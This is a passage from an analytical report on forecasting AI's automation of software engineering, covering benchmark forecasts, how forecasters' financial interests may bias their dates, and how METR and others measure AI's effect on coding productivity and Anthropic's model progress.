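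LEAP's experts greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, they expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%.

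That score came from the problems for the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's problems change over time. According to a note under the institute's post, the hard set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Five successes in 15 attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Because the question is decided by the best score on any set, one model's lucky result on one set can settle it. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

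The time-horizon question stays open until the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach 6.7 hours by the end of the year, or about 12 hours if it doubled every four months.

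METR's staff were not certain of such fast growth either. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, a Manifold page, quotes an informal poll in which about a dozen of them gave an average 68% chance that a 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in May.

### What a year's accuracy shows about later dates

The errors go in both directions, and their direction does not depend simply on whether a panel is mixed or made up of enthusiasts. The AI 2025 respondents gave forecasts that were too low for Cybench and expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. A forecaster therefore can't correct a panel's dates by moving all of them earlier or later by a fixed amount.

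Given LEAP's record, anyone who uses the panel's median forecast for next year's coding benchmark score should probably raise it and allow for a large error. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The AI 2025 respondents, by contrast, allowed for enough uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 146 who gave a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the result, 87% gave one that did. But all those ranges were about the same outcome, so this counts as only one successful test.

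In the AI 2025 survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly better at forecasting results on benchmarks related to AI research than those who expected it by then. The two groups' mean scores were 0.06 and −0.01 respectively, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain the difference, so a year of benchmark results barely helped to show which group was right about the date.

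One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, whereas Lifland gives them more weight. High scores next year would not surprise either of them. Similarly, someone who is excellent at forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores may have no special insight into whether AI will learn to find out what customers need.

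LEAP's later dates rely on an assumption that its one-year forecasts don't test. The median expert expects AI to reach an 80% success rate on tasks of eight hours or more in 2030. If the horizon rose from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030, an increase of 1.2 doublings, each doubling would take between two and a half and just over three years, compared with seven months in the same experts' forecast for 2026. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have taken "eight hours or more" to include jobs that last for weeks, which would make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown.

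This forecast could be tested long before 2030. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Closing that gap would take five or six months at the recent pace and under ten months at the long-run pace. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the median expert's forecast for this coding benchmark will have been about three years too late. The experts could still keep 2050 as their date for AGI by arguing that METR's tasks are not much like a job.

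## How funding and other interests shape predictions

Nearly everyone who forecasts the automation of software engineering stands to gain or lose from what other people believe about it. This includes the critics who often complain that company leaders predict it to raise money. Their complaint leaves out their own interests and is too vague to check. To correct for an interest, a reader needs to know which way it would bias a forecast and whether published forecasts lean that way.

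### What people gain from an early date

Raising capital involves the largest sums. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment newsletter Cabot Wealth, reports that the company had also taken on $895 billion of commitments through 2045. Investors will fund this only if they expect enormous profits, and profits are worth more today if they arrive sooner. To use invented numbers, suppose investors expect a company to be worth $5 trillion on the day AI can do all the work of software engineers, and discount future value by 15% a year. If they think that day is six years away, the company is worth $2.2 trillion now. If its chief executive persuades them that it is two years away, the value rises to $3.8 trillion, even though the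 technology hasn't changed. An earlier date raises the company's present value at any discount rate above zero.

Companies that sell coding tools gain in a different way, by attracting customers. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) links the growth that took Anthropic past OpenAI to the release of Claude Code. Customers who expect agents to soon write nearly all code have a reason to buy them now. But engineers often help choose the tools, and few will recommend one whose maker tells their employer to dismiss them. A tool company therefore gains more by predicting that AI will write the code than by predicting that nobody will need the engineers.

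Forecasts also attract staff. Researchers who believe a great change is close want to work where it will happen, or where they can make it safer. Anthropic's workforce grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September with a warning about the dangers of AI, according to an article on the website The State of AI.

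Anyone trying to influence regulation benefits from urgency, because officials have more reason to act on advice if little time is left. This holds whether the adviser wants safety rules, more power stations or export controls. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic sent the White House's science office recommendations for a national AI plan in March 2025. In them, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes how Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, campaigned for limits on chip exports to China and drew a public rebuke from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips. Some of Amodei's critics think he wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors.

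Non-profit groups and commentators mostly have no models to sell, but they need donors or readers. A forecast of automation in 2027 gives donors more reason to give now than a forecast of 2050 does, and it is more exciting to read about. But a group that people fund for its accuracy loses credibility with every missed date. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of full coding automation three to five years later, a change that would work against any effort to keep donors alarmed.

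### What people gain from a late date

A consultancy that charges for its programmers' time has reason to tell clients that they will keep needing programmers. Many consultancies also sell help with adopting AI, so their interests conflict. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a project with Accenture as the partner that returned seven times its cost. According to Cabot Wealth, Accenture has since capped its own spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee, though staff can exceed the cap by charging the cost to a particular budget. The cap may only reflect ordinary cost control, but outsiders can compare it with the sales material.

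Established software vendors don't want their shareholders to think that customers will replace subscriptions with programs that an agent builds in a weekend. Nadella expects the software engineering profession to continue, and Microsoft has long sold tools to its members. He may well be right, but readers who discount Amodei's forecasts because of commercial interest have the same reason to discount Nadella's.

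Sceptical writers also have audiences, which may influence their predictions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave Anthropic no chance of meeting its financial projections. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that anyone so certain should offer odds to match. It is reasonable to ask this of both sides, because a writer who offers long odds and is wrong loses money.

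Engineers have the most obvious interest in a late date, since automation threatens their income and standing. They also know what the job involves. An engineer who says that an agent can't find out what a customer wants may be speaking from fear of losing work, from years of dealing with customers, or from both. Asking engineers about specific tasks would help to separate the two, because "Which of last month's tasks could you have handed over completely?" leaves less room for wishful thinking than "Will AI replace you?"

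### The Mechanize essay

The researchers Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the economy. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), they predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of lines of code, but that the whole job might survive until a "surprisingly late point in time". They expect AI to take over a large share of other white-collar work first, so software engineering would be among the first office jobs to be partly automated and among the last to be fully automated.

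Besides compilers, they cite web development. In 2000, a web developer had to write a lot of JavaScript by hand to make a page scroll endlessly. By 2025, a few lines and a ready-made library were enough, yet employment had grown. They expect engineers to spend the time saved on deciding what an application should include, planning features, testing and coordinating teams. They regard full automation as much harder, because it would require an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer.

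According to the essay, AI falls short of this mainly because it lacks suitable training data, not because of its algorithms. The essay compares the situation in 2025 to trying to train GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. It proposes starting with recordings of professionals at work, then having models practise by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces called environments, which contain tasks, tools and an automatic grader. The environments of 2025 were poor, and the essay likens training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once.

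Grading is harder still. A program can easily check whether new code passes existing tests, but it is much harder to check whether an agent has understood a customer who can't specify what they want, or whether its code will still be easy to change in two years. Erdil and colleagues argue that without grades for these harder tasks, nobody can tell whether an AI could work as an independent engineer or only save engineers time. They expect better environments to enable models to learn on the job from their own successes and failures.

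Erdil and colleagues have a commercial interest in this argument. They run a company that develops environments and benchmarks, and they say its immediate goal is to remove the bottleneck they describe. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

One company that sells environments for training AI models predicts that full automation of software engineering will come late, though one might suspect it of exaggerating how soon automation will come. The late date doesn't show that the company is disinterested, because a long transition that needs better and better environments suits it well. Its customers would soon stop buying environments if models could do the whole job next year, and would never have started if automation were impossible. A late date also makes the company look less threatening to the engineers it wants to hire.

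Erdil and colleagues' commercial interest is much more relevant to their diagnosis. A company that sells training environments benefits if its customers believe they lack environments rather than better algorithms. An AI developer could test this claim by training otherwise identical models on narrow and varied sets of environments, then comparing them on kinds of work found in neither set. If the claim is right, the model with more varied training should do clearly better. The claim would be wrong if a new algorithm let the narrowly trained model do as well without new environments.

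Their prediction about the order of events has held so far at one company. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the company still employs engineers. The essay gives no dates, so the more interesting half of the prediction can fail only if technology companies stop needing engineers before AI takes over much other office work.

### Claims that can be checked

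If money and other interests really shape forecasts, three things should follow:

- Errors should lean early among people who gain from an early date, and late among people who gain from a late one.
- Forecasters should be bolder in interviews than in documents that expose them to lawsuits.
- Insiders should be bolder than outsiders who have the same information.

Forecasts of full automation can't yet be used to test the claim about errors, because until full automation happens, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. A fair test needs questions that will be settled either way within a year or two, such as a named company's revenue next year or the share of its code that AI writes.

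Suppose a company's leaders have made ten wrong forecasts about software automation, and eight of them predicted progress too early. If early and late errors were equally likely, eight or more of the ten would be early in 5.5% of cases. This is moderate evidence that the leaders tend to predict progress too early, but it doesn't show why. Testing whether money is the reason requires the same count for forecasters with nothing to sell. If eight of their ten errors were also early, the comparison would give no reason to blame the leaders' financial interests.

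*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, most of whom had no AI company to promote. This suggests that people can favour a convenient date without a financial reason, so predictions by people with a financial stake should be compared with predictions by people without one. But the study didn't record who had a financial stake, and findings about predictions two decades ahead may not apply to executives who name a date 18 months away.

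### What share analysts' forecasts show

Research on stock analysts tests the effect of money more directly, because some analysts work for banks that earn fees from the companies being assessed, while others cover the same companies without that tie. Many of their forecasts can also be checked within a year. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank that arranged the share sale, issued 50% more "buy" recommendations soon afterwards than analysts elsewhere. Investors made some allowance for the conflict but not enough, and the shares these analysts recommended then did worse than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts.

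In a 1998 study, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found that analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares gave it better recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher than other analysts'. Earnings forecasts are soon compared with published accounts, which may discourage exaggeration. If AI executives behave in the same way, their forecasts of next quarter's revenue should be fairly reliable and their forecasts of "powerful AI" much less so.

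Part of this pattern may arise because companies choose banks whose analysts already like them, in which case the enthusiasm comes before the fee. After 2002, American regulators separated analysts' research from their banks' other business. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that, after this reform, working for an affiliated bank no longer made an optimistic recommendation more likely. If companies' choice of bank had been the whole explanation, the difference should have persisted. AI forecasting has had no comparable reform, so it is harder to tell whether a forecast reflects the forecaster's convictions or interests.

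### Anthropic's prospectus and its executives' remarks

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time describes itself in a prospectus, which it files on Form S-1. Investors can sue over a materially misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. To win a fraud case over a statement in an interview, they would generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

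American law also protects forecasts less in a first share offering than in later ones. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies, such as those with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Courts can still take warnings into account. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, although a company can be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading. Anthropic could therefore have put a date for automated engineering in its prospectus, but it would have had to be ready to explain the basis. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, regulators may ask a company to substantiate its business claims during the review.

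The table compares what Anthropic and its chief executive had said elsewhere with what press reports and commentators found in the prospectus.

| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AI will soon write 90% of code (March 2025) | Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 |
| Office jobs | AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (2025) | AI could make knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive" |
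| "Powerful AI" | expected in late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | AI that can exceed top human experts in nearly all cognitive fields; no date reported |
| Slowing down | "we will pace the training and deployment" (November 2026) | outside evaluators now; further slowing only if the whole industry takes part |

The clearest difference concerns jobs. Cabot Wealth quotes a passage in which Anthropic values knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year and describes its near-term opportunity as expanding that value. That passage presents investors with the prospect of more productive employees, whereas Amodei's interviews had been about job losses. But in another passage, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company warns of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than that caused by earlier technologies.

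The prospectus describes "powerful AI" in terms nearly as bold as the old forecast's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that such systems would run for weeks with little or no human intervention. Unlike the old forecast, the newspaper's account gives no date, and a claim without a date is much harder to prove wrong, including in court.

Anthropic's central business plan is what it calls "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Mowshowitz reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also claims that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae points out that the company doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code is used without human changes, and that it admits nobody outside the company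 has verified several of its operating figures. Still, Anthropic repeated its claims about AI-written code in a document that investors can sue over, which is a reason to take them more seriously than the same claims made on stage.

Anthropic's prospectus is a poor neutral standard because companies also have a legal incentive to list many dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose many risks. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played the danger down, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones.

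After Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise is compatible with the prospectus if he meant delaying an unsafe model, but not if he meant slowing the company while its competitors carry on.

The comparison gives limited support to the claim that liability makes forecasters cautious. Anthropic seems to have left out dates and job losses, but not ambitious descriptions of the technology. The comparison covers only one company, and Amodei's remarks about jobs were more than a year old by then. The boldest date in the table comes from a formal submission to the government, so the difference isn't simply between speech and writing. Such a submission doesn't expose a company to claims from people who bought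 its shares.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it can claim the 1995 protection for many of its forecasts. Its annual reports could therefore contain bolder predictions even if its executives' beliefs stay the same, and any later comparison will have to allow for this.

### Insiders and outsiders

In late 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI against the public evidence. In its post, Redwood interpreted "we expect" as a probability of about 50% by early 2027 and gave its own estimate of about 6%. The post's author thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years, so the low estimate doesn't reflect general scepticism. A non-profit that works on AI risk would also find it easier to raise money by forecasting an early date than a late one.

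The two sides had different information, however, and later events don't clearly favour either. Redwood Research relied partly on METR's long-run trend, but by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the time horizons that Redwood expected from this trend at the end of the year. Redwood's post also sketches the progress Anthropic should expect to see if powerful AI is to arrive in March 2027. In that sketch, by September 2026 AI usually succeeds at engineering tasks that take people at the company many months. In October, OpenAI's agents were estimated to succeed on only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI is a different company and the sketch was not Anthropic's own, but on these figures progress was faster than the trend Redwood used and far slower than Anthropic's date required.

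Insiders may predict earlier automation than outsiders partly because they have seen models that the public hasn't. Amodei gave a similar reason when he told Big Technology that he had become more outspoken as powerful systems came closer. Lifland and colleagues, who don't sell AI models, moved their forecasts earlier after METR's investigation gave outsiders a partial view of Anthropic's work. This is consistent with some of the insiders' confidence coming from what they had seen. If it had come entirely from financial interests, a closer look should have made outsiders more doubtful.

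The best comparison would follow the same people as their interests change, for example by asking researchers for forecasts before they join an AI company, while they work there and after they sell their shares. Kokotajlo's case comes close to this. He expected rapid progress while he worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, was prepared to give up his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company, and then published some of the earliest dates in the field. One person's forecasts can't show how interests affect predictions in general, but shares in OpenAI evidently weren't the reason his dates stayed early.

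### Sincere belief and costly warnings

People who expect AI to transform the economy soon are more likely to found AI companies, work for them and invest in them. People with large shareholdings would therefore tend to forecast an early transformation even if money never changed anyone's mind. AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it re-examined the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala had used. Researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, at a time when the field offered little money. Sincere forecasters can still be too optimistic, and those at a company where most people share their view may hear few objections.

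Some forecasts also seem to work against the forecaster's interests. Anthropic warned investors that an accident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public anger and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. The investment researcher Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can grow as planned. Acting on Amodei's calls for a slowdown could cost Anthropic revenue.

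The argument has limits. The State of AI's article points out that open talk of danger had long set Anthropic apart from its competitors, which helped its business. Investors weren't visibly put off either, since the shares rose by more than 34% on their first day of trading. A forecast goes against the forecaster's interests only if it leads customers, investors or regulators to do something the forecaster would rather they didn't.

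### How to discount a forecast

A reader can allow for a forecaster's interests in five steps:

1. Write down the event, the date and the probability. If an executive says only that AI "could" do something, don't supply a date or a number on the speaker's behalf.
2. Separate reports from forecasts. Anthropic's figure of 90% is a report, so the question is how the company counted. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for the records, not an answer to what they contain.
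3. Decide which way the forecaster's interests push before reading the argument. If they push both ways, as with the date in the Mechanize essay, leave the date alone.
4. Look for the same belief where an error would cost more, such as in a prospectus, a bet, or decisions about hiring and spending.
5. Estimate how likely the forecaster would be to make this statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Then update by the ratio of the two.

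The last step repeats the calculation for announcements that programmers will soon be unnecessary, except that the ratio now depends on who is speaking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% probability that AI will do all the coding at a leading company by the end of 2028. A neutral and fairly good forecaster would predict it 80% of the time if it were going to happen and 20% if it weren't, a ratio of 4. An executive who sells coding agents would predict it 95% of the time if it were going to happen and 60% if it weren't, a ratio of about 1.6.

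| Who speaks | Says it will happen by then | Says it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral forecaster | 50% | 6% |
| Executive who sells coding agents | 28% | 3% |

The executive's prediction still raises the probability, though much less than the neutral forecaster's. An interest makes a statement weaker evidence, but rarely makes it evidence for the opposite. Someone who lowers the estimate to 10% because the executive "would say that" has overcorrected.

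The same adjustment gives more weight to forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest, as the right-hand column shows. An executive who sells coding agents and says they won't be good enough by 2028 moves the estimate further than a neutral forecaster who says so. Lin and McNichols found a similar reaction among investors, who sold more heavily when an underwriter's own analyst rated a share only "hold" than when an unaffiliated analyst did. On the sceptical side, Cabot Wealth's newsletter concludes that Anthropic's products do little for most office workers and that the AI boom is nearly over, but concedes that the results in software are impressive, including a 151% rise in output per developer at Salesforce. That figure comes from Anthropic's own sales material and needs checking, but Cabot had no reason to overstate results that weaken its argument.

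When several executives make similar predictions, a reader shouldn't give each one full weight as evidence. If five companies sell similar tools to the same investors, their leaders would probably make similar predictions whether or not those predictions were true. If each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, treating all five as independent would raise the reader's probability that the forecast is true from 20% to 72%. Treating them as equivalent to one and a half independent predictions would raise it to about a third.

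## Choosing what to measure as the outcome

Even a forecaster with no stake in a prediction can misjudge it by measuring the wrong thing. At Anthropic in autumn 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code by the company's own count, staff felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The company still employed engineers, which is compatible with those figures because code share, perceived productivity, the pace of model improvement and employment are different outcomes. The figures that are easiest to count are the weakest evidence about whether a company needs engineers.

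### The share of code that AI writes

The share of a company's code written by AI is easy to measure because it can be counted automatically. Google has reported a share of 75%. Anthropic reported over 80% of its merged code in mid-2026 and over 90% of its code contributions that September. Both companies do their own counting, but the rise at Anthropic is too large to be a counting error, since The Decoder reports that the share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

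The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. When Anthropic gave its figure of 80%, its leaders put the share at over 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines, 80% of them written by AI, and also run 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts written entirely by AI. Counting the scripts raises the share from 80% to 90%, although the engineers' work is the same. The share also depends on how the company decides who wrote each line. If an agent drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 30, the company could credit the agent with 100 or with 70.

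A high share doesn't even mean that people write less code. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If people wrote nearly all the code in the earlier period, the amount they still write, relative to that period, is

(1 − AI's share) × growth in total code.

If AI writes 80% of the code and total code per engineer has grown eightfold, the average engineer would be writing 60% more code by hand than before (0.2 × 8 = 1.6). If AI's share is 90%, the average engineer would be writing 20% less. Individual engineers differ widely from the average, and The Decoder also quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months.

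Code volume is also easy to inflate, because agents tend to write at length whether or not anyone needs the code. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A few months later, the company claimed in its prospectus a 45-fold increase in daily code per engineer for the third quarter, compared with 2024. The baselines differ slightly, but the two figures imply that code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. A change in what the company counts, or a large increase in low-value code, seems more likely than a fivefold rise in useful work.

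An outside auditor could settle a prediction about code share with fairly little work by drawing merged changes at random, checking the editing records to see who produced each line, and counting only lines still in use after, say, 90 days. With 400 changes of similar size and a true share of 80%, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, so the audit could distinguish 75% from 90% but not from 78%.

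### Speed in controlled trials

Controlled trials measure whether AI makes engineers faster, instead of relying on the engineers' own impressions. METR ran the best-known one in 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints its abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The same developers worked under both conditions, so the comparison wasn't between two groups that might differ in skill.

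The table converts each change in working time into a speed-up with the formula 1/(1 + change in time).

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

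The 95% interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on code they knew well, where an assistant probably helps least. Developers may continue to overestimate their speed as tools improve. Even after finishing the work, they believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, while their measured speed was 0.84 times what it was without AI, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4x would mean an actual uplift of 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to other people and better tools.

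METR cannot fully explain the gap. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese-language article about the trial, participant Quentin Anthony compared the tools to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything at once. He kept pressing it because that was more fun than the hard alternative.

In a follow-up trial that METR (2026) published in February, newly recruited developers worked an estimated 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it, and returning developers about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

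METR's trial can understate the speed-up from AI if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI makes five of them 1.1 times as fast and the other five four times as fast. The speed-up over all ten tasks is 10/(5/1.1 + 5/4) = 1.7x, but METR measures 1.1x if the developer keeps the second five out of the trial. Task times can also be ambiguous. If someone supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks, each task took two hours by the clock, or 40 minutes if the two hours are divided among the tasks.

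Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks, but they again rely on people's impressions. In a May survey, METR (2026) tried to get more precise answers by asking separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The two can differ a lot when AI encourages people to do extra work that is quick but not worth much. One question also asked for estimates for March 2025 and March 2027, so METR could compare the 2027 estimates with what people report then.

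Company surveys are usually cruder. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such estimates hard to calibrate. The choice of average also affects the result. A forum post by wunan quotes a discussion of an Anthropic system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x but a mean above 3x.

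Even a well-run trial can show that AI helps engineers but not that it can replace them, because a developer takes part under both conditions. Researchers could add a third condition in which an agent works on the task without a developer. Reviewers who don't know who did the work would then decide whether to accept it.

### Output that reaches users

Nate Rush, one of the 2025 trial's researchers, told IBM that time saved is only one part of productivity. He doesn't think any single metric is the right one, and he points to the SPACE framework, which combines satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. For a prediction about automation, performance is the most useful of these, because customers pay for working software.

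Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than releases of finished software. One would expect this if AI speeds up only part of the process. If writing code took 30% of the time between an idea and a release, and AI made it three times as fast, Brooks's formula would give only 1/(0.7 + 0.3/3) = 1.25 times as many releases.

The difference between coding activity and releases is therefore worth tracking over time. If agents learn to review, test and deploy code as well as they write it, releases should start to catch up. If the difference persists as agents write more code, people are probably still doing the slow parts of the work, though the team may instead lack good ideas or customers.

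Each count of output has its own weakness. A team can split one change into ten pull requests, and an agent can do so easily. Nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests in a day, but that count doesn't measure how much the product improved. Releases are harder to inflate because they involve more steps, although a company can still publish small updates more often. Customer use is even harder to inflate, but it also depends on marketing, price and luck.

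Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code volume assumed that each new line was as useful and concise as an old one. A company could test that assumption with its own records by comparing how often it has to fix or remove AI-written and human-written code within six months, and how many lines agents and people use for similar features. If agents need three times as many lines per feature, eight times as much code produces about 2.7 times as many features.

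### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most ambitious attempt to measure AI's effect inside a company, focusing on how fast the company's models improve rather than on code. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by TheZvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, code and pull-request counts, spending on agents, staff surveys and internal documents about autonomous research. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

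METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval reflects the uncertainty within one method, and the choice of method adds more. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR judged overall, based partly on non-public evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not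 be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed among themselves.

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three most recent finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders who track only public models therefore see the acceleration late, and may not see all of it.

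#### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but says it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% applies to the increase over the old pace, not to all progress. If the overall pace is *m* times the old one and AI caused a share *s* of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1). METR's central figures give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which matches the 1.7 that surprised the AI Futures Project.

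| Overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.40x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2.8x | 1.90x | 2.44x |

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation. Progress at the frontier of AI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor, and their pace was roughly steady before and after the change. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

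This is a serious objection, because it explains why the change was sudden, which a gradual improvement in AI assistance does not. METR partly allows for it, accepting that other causes mattered in late 2025 but arguing that AI's share has grown since. A one-time gain should leave a straight line with a steeper slope, while growing help from AI should make the line keep bending upwards. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. Another year of scores should help settle the question, unless a new training method makes the causes hard to separate again.

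Other errors could make progress look faster or slower than it is. The index covers tasks that a computer can check, on which AI tends to improve fastest, and Anthropic may have trained its models too closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

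#### What staff reported, and what AI did alone

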